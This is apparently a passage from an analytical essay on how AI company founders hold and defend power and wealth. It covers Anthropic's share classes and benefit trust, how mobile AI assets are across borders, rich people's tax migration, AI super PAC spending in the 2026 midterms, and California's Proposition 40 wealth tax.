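The founders' wedge is now about the same as Zuckerberg's, whichever count is right, and it will be several times larger once they fulfill their pledges. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98 percent of their stake and still keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2 percent of Anthropic and still have most of the votes. These figures slightly understate their voting power because the founders can also vote their Class A shares.

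The pledges don't fit Winters's theory of wealth defence well, because Anthropic's founders have arranged to give away most of their money while keeping their power. Morck and his colleagues would expect the founders to remain very influential, since they would still direct a company worth over a trillion dollars.

### The trust that elects most of the board

The main difference between Anthropic and Meta is that the founders' majority at Anthropic does not elect most of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. It has five seats, four of them filled, and no trustee may have a financial interest in the company. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic describes the trust as an attempt to adapt the company's governance to the challenges of transformative AI, meaning AI able to do most economically valuable work. The trustees are Neil Shah, who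 chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

Directors whom these people chose could in principle dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but the trust had not used all its power before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the trust was entitled to fill four of the seven board seats but had left one vacant. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. As chief executive, Amodei could break a tie. The trust would presumably have filled the fourth seat if it had wanted to be able to overrule him.

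Others can also overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by the lawyers who designed it and published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a safeguard that lets a supermajority of stockholders override the trust. The required supermajority grows over time as the technology becomes more powerful. Before the listing, loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Under the structure in the October filing, according to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The Class E shares presumably exist for this purpose.

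So the trust's independence depends on the staff, who own a lot of stock and mostly joined to work for the founders. If the trustees tried to remove Amodei over safety, they would need at least some employees to put safety above their loyalty and their savings. Anthropic hires many people who care about safety, so this could happen. But the trust is a much weaker check than its power to elect most of the board suggests.

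The trust will matter more once the founders' share lapses. Its own share has no expiry date, so it will still elect most of the directors, and public shareholders will elect the rest. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees choose their own successors, so whoever holds the seats when the founders leave will strongly influence who runs the company for decades.

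### Founders without the votes

OpenAI's chief executive has no special votes and, as far as is known, no shares. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It held about 26 percent of the company after the restructuring of October 2025, which OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The foundation and the company then had almost the same directors, so in practice the foundation was supervising itself. In June, Fortune (2026) covered a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, partly because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could at that time end its trust. One critic told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure kept its shares from getting a good price.

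Sam Altman has nonetheless been hard to remove. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, which it had the legal right to do. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left the board.

The situation at Nvidia was similar in November 2026. Every Nvidia share carries one vote, and the company's bylaws let the board dismiss the chief executive at any time and for any reason. Huang, who co-founded the company and had led it for 33 years, was its largest individual shareholder, with about 3.58 percent. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that two large fund managers, Vanguard and BlackRock, each held more than 7 percent. Huang could not have elected a director on his own.

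On 10 November, news broke of [founder]'s relationship with a businesswoman whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese spy. He admitted to an affair, and two days later [company] announced that he had resigned as chief executive and director. The board did not formally dismiss him, but *[article title]* ([author, year]) mentions reports that it was already discussing a replacement. The board accepted the resignation unanimously, and on 17 November its chair, [name], told investors that it did not intend to reinstate him.

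*Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump wrote on 22 November that he hoped Nvidia would bring Huang back. The next day, all ten directors voted to reinstate him. Nvidia explained that talks with Huang had convinced the board that he was candid, and that input from senior officials had convinced it that he posed no national security risk. An internal investigation continues.

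It is hard to tell what changed the directors' minds. Trump believes that his intervention was crucial, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026). The directors also had a financial reason to reinstate Huang. Dotson reports that Nvidia's shares fell almost 33 percent after Huang admitted the affair and rose around 29 percent after he returned. Fears about export controls probably caused some of the fall, but the rise suggests that investors thought the company was worth much more with him. Kathleen Day, who teaches at Johns Hopkins, told the Associated Press that shareholders should demand a new board, though those who bid up the stock apparently disagreed.

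Altman and Huang show that a founder can survive without votes if staff, investors or a president consider him indispensable, but this is less secure than holding the votes. Huang lost his job for eleven days, and when he returned, he publicly owed his job to the president. Nobody at Meta could have made Zuckerberg resign. A government that wants to discipline an AI company can pressure a board that answers to ordinary shareholders, but it has much less to gain from pressuring a board picked by the founder.

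### Cohen on corporate law

Cohen argues in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025) that technology founders owe part of their power to inventive corporate law. She thinks Winters's theory of wealth defense leaves out what the rich do to increase their wealth and power, which she calls wealth offense. Share structures are one of her main examples. Companies that raised money from the public to grow used to have to accept more accountability in return, but multi-class shares let founders raise the money without doing so.

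She traces the device to lawyers who developed it for closely held companies, in fields such as publishing, that wanted access to the stock market. In the 1980s companies used it to defend against hostile takeovers, and around 2000 technology start-ups adopted it to keep their founders in charge. Later versions guarantee founders' control more directly. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave its three founders a third class of stock that guarantees them 49.99 percent of the votes, which makes it a close precedent for Anthropic's Class F share.

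Cohen also explains why nobody stops founders from keeping control, with the result, she writes, that "corporate choices are personal choices". Ordinary shareholders know they are powerless but are content with their profits. Venture capitalists could insist on different terms when they fund a start-up, but many are former founders who benefited from the same terms.

Cohen's account of how founders keep control is persuasive, but her explanation of how their companies behave is less so. She argues that the dominant technology companies make more than the usual number of illegal or inexplicable decisions, and her examples include Amazon, which has ordinary shares, and Twitter after Musk had bought it outright. The companies' size or market power might explain the same conduct. She acknowledges that many companies with two classes of stock fail and that some dominant companies have never had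 two classes. Cohen then extends the idea to society as a whole, where she expects technology oligarchs to make the decisions and everyone else to live with them. Evidence about share structures can offer little support for this political prediction.

### Arguments for and against founder control

The main argument for founder control is that it protects long-term aims from investors who want quick returns. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Suppose Anthropic delayed a model for six months because it had failed a safety test, and its shares fell by a third. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh the public interest against profit. But shareholders could still replace them at the next election if they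 had enough votes. Without the special share, the founders together would hold only a small minority of the votes.

Founders' votes protect whatever they decide, and they could just as well decide to release the model. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he reads it as ruling out a slowdown unless the rest of the industry joins in. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) similarly argues that the same few people could shape the rules for Claude for years, whether or not their judgment is good.

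Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the best-known case against lasting founder control in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that a founder may be the best person to run a company when it lists, but argue that this advantage tends to shrink as skills go out of date and markets change. The potential harm from keeping the founder in control tends to grow, because founders usually sell shares over time and so bear less of the damage from their own mistakes. A controller who owns a fraction *a* of a company gains from any decision whose private benefit is larger than *a* times the company's loss. If a decision reduced Anthropic's value by $100 billion, the founders would together lose about $10 billion today, but only $2 billion after giving away 80 percent of their shares. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as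 ten years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

For an AI company, this argument partly works in reverse. A founder with little money at stake loses less by hiding a mistake or rewarding friends, but also loses less by delaying a dangerous product. Anyone who thinks the profit motive is the main danger in AI should therefore want the people in charge to own less of the company, while those who worry more about a few people's unchecked judgment should want them to have fewer votes. Anthropic's structure helps with the first concern and makes the second worse, though the trust and the rule that ends the founders' share make it better than Meta's or Alphabet's on the second. Even so, most of Anthropic's founders are in their thirties and forties, so their control could easily last longer than the ten years Bebchuk and Kastiel have in mind.

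Investors in founder-controlled companies have done well so far. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has tracked American listings since 1980. Lichtenberg reports from Ritter's data that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Multi-class structures have also become more common, accounting for 41 percent of all listings in 2025, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

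These returns don't show that founder control makes companies perform better. Founders of the most promising companies can demand the best terms, so companies with founder control may have been stronger to begin with. Three years is also too short to test the objection to perpetual control. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that seven or more years after listing, companies with perpetual founder control traded at a discount to those whose extra votes had an expiry date. His evidence fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's view that founder control is worth more at first than later. Neither set of figures measures the political influence that worried Morck and his colleagues, since shareholders may well profit from a founder who gets his way with the government.

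## Which parts of an AI fortune can leave a country

Voting control protects a founder from other shareholders but not from governments, which can tax a company, refuse it licences or seize it. An owner who can easily move assets out of a government's reach has less to fear from these measures. Political scientists call this ease of movement asset mobility. An AI fortune is hard to classify because it combines shares that can be sold quickly with data centres that can't be moved.

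### Why mobile wealth gets better terms

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, explained why rulers negotiate with some taxpayers and order others to pay. Suppose a king needs money for a war. He can tax a landowner without asking, because the land can't be moved abroad. But a wool merchant can trade through a foreign port, so the king has to offer the merchant something in return, such as a say over policy. Taxpayers with more mobile assets get better terms. Bates and Lien drew their model from the rise of parliaments in Western Europe. On their account, parliaments began partly as a concession to people who could take their money elsewhere.

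The political scientist Carles Boix used capital mobility to explain when the rich accept democracy. In the model in *Democracy and inequality* (Boix, 2001), voters choose a flat tax and share the revenue equally. At a tax rate *t*, a person with income *y* in a country with average income *a* loses *t* × (*y* − *a*). The rich accept democracy if this loss is smaller than the cost of the repression needed to prevent it. Suppose the average income is $50,000, a rich person makes $1,050,000, and repression would cost each rich person $300,000. If voters set the tax at 60 percent, democracy costs the rich person $600,000, so repression is cheaper. But if capital can flee, a tax that high would bring in little revenue, and voters might settle for 20 percent. Democracy then costs the rich person $200,000, so the rich accept it.

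Boix therefore expects the owners of mines and plantations to try hard to control the state, and the owners of mobile capital to care much less. He contrasts commercial Athens, which was partly democratic, with Sparta, which was not. *Empirical Evidence* (Boix, 2015), a chapter of his 2003 book *Democracy and Redistribution*, tests the theory on data from 1850 to 1990. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman later found conflict over redistribution in just over half of the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000, so the theory explains some regime changes but far from all.

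Another objection is that mobile owners may not ask for rights. According to a research brief from the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics, those powerful enough to bargain tend to evade their obligations or seek special treatment instead, and they hold the state to account only once they can't escape it. AI companies seem likely to do the same. A company choosing between two sites for a data centre will probably ask for a tax exemption rather than better courts.

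People who dislike an authority can leave it or try to change it, responses the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. A believable threat to leave can make voice more effective, but people who can leave easily have less reason to stay and argue.

Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), his study of multinational companies, that a company loses bargaining power once it has invested. An oil company deciding where to drill can make governments compete for its investment. Once it has built its wells and pipelines, the government can raise taxes, and the company will keep pumping as long as it covers its running costs. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Chile's nationalisation of its American-owned copper mines in 1971 is a standard example. In 1987 Stephen Kobrin found that the pattern was much weaker in manufacturing, especially where technology changed quickly,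 because the host country still needed whatever the company would develop next.

### What can move and what can't

The cost of moving depends on the part of the fortune and on which government the owner wants to escape:

| Part of the fortune | To another American state | Out of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's home and tax residence | Easy | Possible, but costly for citizens |
| Shares | Move with the owner | Still within reach of American law |
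| Company's legal domicile | Fairly easy | Very hard |
| Model weights and source code | Easy | Quick to copy, hard to profit from |
| Staff and their know-how | Moderate | Slow and partial |
| Chips | Moderate | Many destinations need a licence |
| Data centres and power contracts | Impossible | Impossible |
| Customers and government approvals | Mostly unaffected | Partly lost |

American citizens owe federal income tax wherever they live, so a founder who moves to Dubai saves little unless he also gives up his citizenship. A wealthy person who gives up citizenship owes capital gains tax as if he had sold everything the day before. An Anthropic founder with shares worth $28.5 billion, which cost almost nothing to acquire, would owe about $5.7 billion at the 20 percent federal rate. The best time to give up citizenship is therefore before the shares become valuable, and it is too late for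 Anthropic's founders to do that. Eduardo Saverin, who co-founded Facebook, moved to Singapore in 2009 and gave up his citizenship months before the company listed in 2012. *The Myth of Millionaire Tax Flight* (Young 2018) cites estimates that he saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

A founder who leaves the United States still owns shares in an American company, which still pays American taxes. The US government can also freeze a foreigner's shares through sanctions. The founder could gradually sell the shares and keep the money elsewhere, but another government would then have power over it. In 2022, Britain froze the wealth of Russian businessmen who had kept it in London to protect it from Moscow.

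Companies can move their legal home from one U.S. state to another fairly easily. Tesla and SpaceX both moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla. Moving abroad is much harder. If a company's existing shareholders own at least 80 percent of its new foreign parent, the United States taxes the parent as an American company. Selling to a foreign buyer would avoid this rule, but a federal committee screens such purchases for security risks and the president can block them. Since January 2025, the United States has also restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies, and the restrictions apply to American citizens wherever they live.

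### Why stolen weights earn little

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its answers, and they are the main product of training. Frontier companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but two trillion weights stored at one byte each would fill two terabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could send them abroad in about four and a half hours, and source code would take less time because it is smaller.

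But a copy of the weights would not bring in much money by itself. Serving millions of customers takes enormous numbers of chips, and large businesses are unlikely to buy from a company whose right to the model is in dispute. The original owner could also sue anyone who sold it in the United States or allied countries. The copy would lose value quickly, since rivals soon catch up with any frontier model. Its new owner would then need more chips, and people who know how to train a better model.

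An AI company moving its own weights abroad would not face the problem of stolen goods, but it would still need the US government to tolerate the move. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The episode suggests how quickly a government could block such a transfer if a company attempted one.

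Much of the knowledge of how to train models is in people's heads, so it moves only when staff do. Staff can move fast, as the threatened exodus from OpenAI to Microsoft showed, but Microsoft was another American company and already had the chips they needed. Moving abroad also means dealing with visas, schools and spouses' careers. A small company can manage this, as Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, did when it moved to Singapore. Moving the whole staff of a frontier company would be much harder.

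AI chips are easy to ship, but the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones since October 2022. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including those that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for Nvidia. A frontier company that moved to the Gulf would therefore still need the American government's permission to buy Nvidia's best chips, and would need it again every few years as its chips went out of date. This is the main reason leaving the United States would not free a company from the American government.

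### Nine hundred billion dollars of commitments

Data centres and their power supplies are the least mobile part of an AI fortune. Anthropic has committed $900 billion to computing power and infrastructure, of which $70 billion is due within twelve months. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came to about $44 billion at an annual rate, so the total commitment equals about twenty years of revenue, and the amount due within twelve months equals more than one and a half years.

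Anthropic will rent much of this capacity. If a government seizes a rented building, the landlord loses it, but a tenant who moves away usually still owes the rent. Anthropic could not simply move abroad, because it would be paying for two sets of data centres. Some of the contracts may cover foreign sites or let Anthropic transfer its capacity to another customer, so the commitments tying it to the United States are at most $900 billion and may be less.

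Vernon's account of timing also applies to American states. Texas and Georgia offered incentives to attract data centres, but in November 2026, Ortutay reports, both elected governors who had vowed to stop new construction. Companies that have already built there can't move their buildings to a friendlier state. A ban on new sites could help them by making existing capacity scarcer, but a later governor could raise their taxes or electricity prices. The companies would have some protection that an oil company with a well lacks, because their chips need replacing every few years. If a state asked for too much, they could put the next generation of chips somewhere else, much as Kobrin's manufacturers could withhold their next technology.

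A company that leaves a country can't take its customers or government approvals with it. If it left the United States, it would want to keep selling to American businesses, and it could do so only with the US government's consent. Even companies that stay can find it hard to remain neutral between governments. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a forum of essays in the *Review of International Studies*, gives the example of Apple, which tried to keep both the American and Chinese markets and moved part of its production to India and Vietnam. The Trump administration then rebuked it for not moving production to the United States.

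### How often the rich leave

Politicians often warn that the rich will flee higher taxes. The best-known American test of this claim is a 2016 study by the sociologist Cristobal Young and three co-authors. They used 45 million tax records from all 3.7 million people who earned at least $1 million in any year from 1999 to 2011, and counted a person as having moved if the state on their return changed.

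The millionaires moved less often than other Americans. Young reports that when they did move, 47 percent went to a state with lower taxes and 32 percent to one with higher taxes. He counts the difference, 15 percent of moves, as tax migration, which is about three in every thousand millionaires each year. The difference almost disappears without moves to and from Florida, where the beaches may also attract people. Young (2026), in *Millionaire Migration and the Taxation of Top Incomes*, adds that people who earn a million year after year are less likely to move than those who do so once, but more likely to choose a low-tax state when they move.

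Young's explanation is that people become rich in places where they have colleagues, clients and families, and lose many of these ties by leaving. Young and Lurie, in *Taxing the Rich*, tested this on seven years of data spanning the 2017 federal tax law, which made low-tax states more attractive, and the pandemic, which loosened people's ties to their offices. They found that taxes mattered at the margin but local ties mattered more. Equitable Growth's *Taxing the rich*, a summary of the research, puts the elasticity of the millionaire population with respect to the top tax rate at 0.14, so a 10 percent change in the rate goes with a change of about 1.4 percent in the number of millionaires.

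Most people in these studies were doctors, lawyers and executives with high salaries, so they are a poor guide to founders with billions in stock. Moretti and Wilson (2023), in *Taxing Billionaires*, studied the Forbes 400 instead. The federal government used to give a credit for state estate taxes, so a billionaire's estate owed about the same total tax in any state. After Congress began to phase out the credit in 2001, billionaires had a reason to leave states that kept an estate tax, and Moretti and Wilson found that 35 percent of those living in such states did. Most states would still raise more from an estate tax than they would lose from departures.

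This is a much larger response than Young found, even among billionaires. He followed the 2010 Forbes 400 for five years and found that only 22 had moved to another state, ten of them to Florida. None left California, although it raised its top income tax rate by three percentage points in that period. The two results are compatible, because a founder who never sells shares has little taxable income and so pays little income tax, while an estate tax applies to the whole fortune. On this evidence, a state tax on wealth, such as the one in California's Proposition 40, would drive away more AI founders than a higher income tax.

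Billionaires on the Forbes list are more likely to die than to move abroad, according to The Guardian's *If you tax the rich, they won't leave* (2017). The strongest evidence on international moves comes from Scandinavia, where governments kept detailed records of what people owned. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025) compared Swedes who paid the wealth tax with less wealthy Swedes before and after the country abolished the tax in 2007. The wealthy became 30 percent less likely to leave after the abolition. Because so few had been leaving, a one-point increase in the tax rate would reduce the number of wealthy taxpayers by only about 2 percent in the long run.

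The Swedish tax exempted private businesses in which the owner held more than 25 percent, so the people most like AI founders often paid little of it. Denmark taxed business assets in full, and Jakobsen and colleagues found similar responses there. The evidence from Norway is less reassuring for governments. Blandhol (2025), in *Curbing Tax Flight?*, found that departures among affected households rose roughly tenfold in the year Norway raised its wealth tax, and that 40 percent of the households that left owned firms. Nearly 98 percent of the affected households still stayed.

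| Group | Kind of move | Share moving per year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All American taxpayers, 1999–2011 | Between states | 2.9% | Young |
| Americans earning over $1 million, 1999–2011 | Between states | 2.4% | Young |
| Forbes 400, 2010–2015 | Between states | About 1.1% | Young |
| Richest tenth of Swedes, 1999–2006 | Abroad | 0.2% | Jakobsen and colleagues |
| Richest 0.1% of Danes, 1989–1996 | Abroad | 0.4% | Jakobsen and colleagues |
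| Norwegians affected by the wealth tax, before the rise | Abroad | 0.2% | Blandhol |
| The same group, in the year of the rise | Abroad | Over 2% | Blandhol |

When an owner left Sweden, employment in the owner's businesses fell by 33 percent on average. But other Swedish firms absorbed 45 percent of the businesses that closed, and the workers lost little in the long run. Many owners kept running their companies from abroad. So a founder can leave without the company leaving too, and a government that loses a resident billionaire may keep most of what it cares about.

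These studies all count people who left, but much of the influence of the rich comes from the possibility that they might leave. Sweden's new government abolished the wealth tax mainly because it feared losing entrepreneurs. One of the politicians behind the change pointed out that the owners of IKEA, Tetra Pak and H&M had all moved abroad. Few people had left, however, and Jakobsen and colleagues calculate that migration cost the government only 22 cents for each extra dollar the tax raised, compared with 54 cents for avoidance, evasion and lower saving.

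### Founding a new jurisdiction

Some technology investors have proposed building places with their own laws. The Seasteading Institute, founded in 2008 according to Cato Unbound, wanted floating settlements in international waters that would compete for residents. Nobody has built a lasting one. An American bitcoin investor and his partner lived briefly on a small platform off Thailand in 2019, until the Thai navy towed it away.

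In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities, which would have their own legal systems inside poorer countries. OxPol's *Is The Charter Cities Moment Here?* explains that a foreign country would guarantee each city's rules. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known attempt at something similar, though a private company runs it. It has buildings, residents and its own business regulations. But Honduras repealed the law behind it in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that such zones were unconstitutional. Próspera's parent company has claimed almost $11 billion in compensation. Like Vernon's oil wells, such a zone depends on a host government that can change the terms after investors have built.

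The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan proposed the "network state", an online community that acquires land and eventually wins diplomatic recognition. No country has recognised one. Praxis, which has raised money from Silicon Valley investors to build one, tried to buy Greenland. Atal and colleagues report that its founder concluded the Greenlanders "do not want to be bought". Nevada's governor soon backed down from his 2021 proposal to let technology companies set up local governments with their own taxes, courts and schools if they bought at least 78 square miles and invested $1 billion.

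Musk has got further than anyone else with Starbase, the town around SpaceX's launch site in Texas. Residents, most of them connected to the company, voted in 2025 to make it a city. Musk has therefore gained influence over a government that can set local rules but remains subject to Texas and federal law.

Putting computers in orbit would not put them beyond a government's reach either. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia chip in November 2025, and SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The Outer Space Treaty keeps a satellite under the jurisdiction of the country that registers it. An American company also needs federal licences to launch it and to use radio frequencies. Orbit might therefore help a company avoid a state governor's opposition to data centres, but not a president's. Computers on a ship would likewise be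 subject to the laws of the country whose flag the ship flew.

Atal and colleagues conclude that technology oligarchs talk about exit but are trying to consolidate power through the state. They tend to treat everything these people do as part of one plan, though some of the projects look more like hobbies. But the record supports their main point, because every project that made progress needed a government's cooperation.

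### Oil or finance?

An AI fortune is easy to move out of California, like a fortune in finance, but harder to move out of the United States, which makes it more like oil. A founder can move to Texas, reincorporate the company there and run it much as before. Leaving the United States would cost a founder who is a US citizen billions in tax, and the company would still depend on American chips, customers and licences.

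If Boix is right that owners of immobile wealth have the most reason to control the state, AI founders should want influence in Washington far more than equally rich hedge fund managers do. They may also accept more demands from Washington than we would expect of people that rich, because they can't credibly threaten to leave.

An AI company is still a worse thing to seize than an oil field. Oil stays in the ground whoever owns it, but an AI company's researchers could resign and its models would soon be out of date. A government also could not share the company out. Boix points out that a majority can divide fixed assets such as farmland among the population if small plots are as productive as large ones. A data centre split among a million households would be useless for training a frontier model. A government would therefore usually do better to tax or direct an AI company than to confiscate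 it.

This mixture could change if companies became able to train and run the best models with a few thousand chips. A founder could then set up almost anywhere, and AI wealth would become much more like wealth made in finance. So far, though, the cost of staying at the frontier has risen, and most of these fortunes depend on companies staying there.

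## Spending on elections, ballot measures and media

Founders who cannot easily move their companies out of the United States have a strong reason to influence its government. They can fund candidates, fight ballot measures, hire lobbyists, or buy newspapers and social networks. What they get for the money varies widely. In campaigns that ended on 3 November 2026, AI donors and companies spent $79 million on congressional elections and got little for it. In California, billionaires spent several times as much and defeated a proposed tax on their wealth.

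### What money buys

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) is the best-known attempt to measure whose wishes American policy follows. Gilens collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about possible changes in federal policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. He and Page compared the outcomes with the preferences of people on middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and the main interest groups. A change happened about 18 percent of the time when a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45 percent of the time when four-fifths did. Support among people on middle incomes made almost no difference once Gilens and Page accounted for the preferences of the affluent and the interest groups.

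The main objection to their method is based on Branham's point that middle-class and affluent opinion overlap. The two groups' support for the 1,779 proposals correlated at 0.78, so the result depends heavily on the minority of questions that divided them, and ordinary survey error can distort it. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the calculation tends to greatly understate the middle class's influence.

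A bigger problem for a theory of oligarchs is that Gilens and Page used people at the 90th percentile as a stand-in for billionaires, because ordinary surveys reach hardly any billionaires. People at the 90th percentile are at best mass affluent, and the two groups can be rivals on taxes, as they were in the 1920s.

Tax rates are a more direct test of Winters's theory. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing*, cites an estimate by Balkir and colleagues that the 400 richest Americans pay an average tax rate of 24 percent, compared with 30 percent for the whole population and 45 percent for people with high incomes from work. (The 24 percent covers all taxes, so it isn't comparable with Winters's 16.5 percent for 2007.) Winters would expect highly paid employees to pay the highest rates and the owners above them to pay less. These rates don't prove that political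 spending caused the gap, since Congress has other reasons to tax investment lightly, such as the fear that higher taxes would reduce it.

In *The Flexible Few* (2017), Stanislav Markus and Volha Charnysh studied how the richest Ukrainians defended their fortunes as governments changed. They found that oligarchs did better by using flexible tools, such as owning media and funding parties, than by holding office themselves. An owner can change a television station's political line and a donor can fund a different party, but an officeholder is tied to one side, and the next government may punish him for it.

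### AI super PACs in the 2026 midterms

American donors get this flexibility from super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The AI industry had two rival networks of them in 2026, each with one arm supporting Democrats and one supporting Republicans.

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, each gave $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

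Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money went to elections. Even with that condition, a gift that covers a group's other costs can free up other donors' money for campaigning. Public First's donors may also have a commercial interest in its aims, since strict safety rules would cost less for a company that already does most of what they require.

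The networks' advertising had little consistent political content. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad told Utah voters that a Democrat had fought back against MAGA, while another told Texas voters that a Republican was a "MAGA warrior". Donors who pay for both messages presumably care more about having grateful legislators in both parties than about persuading the public.

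By late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42 percent, went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores came second. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of advanced AI models. Stan gives slightly higher figures for the race, with $8.1 million from Leading the Future opposing Bores and about $15 million from Public First supporting him.

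Leading the Future beat a prominent critic while spending roughly half as much as its rival. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the district's representative will probably hold much the same views on AI as the critic. If the aim was to deter other politicians from regulating AI, the race served it poorly, because it showed that a candidate could support AI safety and still win.

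The networks became cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by 29 October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. The most its affiliates spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

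Press accounts often combine this money with the much larger sums from cryptocurrency companies, whose super PAC network, Fairshake, was the model for the AI networks. Molly White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts $250 million from the two industries together. The combined figure makes the AI industry seem to have spent more, and lost more badly, than it did.

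| | AI | Crypto |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $79 million | $170 million |
| Most expensive contest | New York's 12th District primary, $21.3 million across both sides | Ohio Senate, $64 million on one side |
| Largest loss in the general election | South Carolina Senate, $4.1–4.8 million | Ohio Senate, $64 million |

On the morning after the election, the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side across the twelve, about 86 percent of it in Ohio. White's race-by-race figures add up to roughly $7 million of AI money behind the losers in the nine defeats, including some spent in primaries. AI and crypto money can't be separated perfectly, since a crypto billionaire funded one super PAC that campaigned mainly on AI regulation. Public First also succeeded in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against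 a Republican congressman who lost his seat.

Win rates are a bad guide to the effect of election spending. Fairshake boasted of winning 86 of the 93 races it entered, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that its candidate was already the favourite in 74 of them. Fairshake won all 74 but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, and about half of its $154.5 million went to losing causes. Backing candidates who are certain to win may still earn some goodwill, but it doesn't change who sits in Congress.

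### Proposition 40

California's Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on each billionaire's net worth and spent 90 percent of the revenue on health care. Its drafters tried to stop billionaires from leaving the state, the usual response to a wealth tax. It would have applied to billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote, so moving after that date would not have avoided the tax. Ballotpedia describes a similar rule for gifts: property worth more than $1 million that the owner transferred after 15 October 2025 for less than its market value would still have counted towards the owner's wealth.

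The tax started at $1 billion of wealth. According to California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained*, the rate fell by 0.1 percentage points for every $2 million that a household was below $1.1 billion. A household with $1.05 billion would have paid 2.5 percent, or about $26 million. An Anthropic founder who lived in California on the cutoff date would have owed about $1.4 billion at the share price of 3 December. Owners could spread the payments over five years for an extra charge, and the tax generally excluded real estate and pensions.

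Supporters expected the tax to raise about $100 billion. They based this figure on roughly 5 percent of the $2 trillion that some 200 Californian billionaires owned, which assumes little tax avoidance and few departures from the state. In the official voter guide, California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, the state's non-partisan Legislative Analyst expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars and to cause an ongoing loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax.

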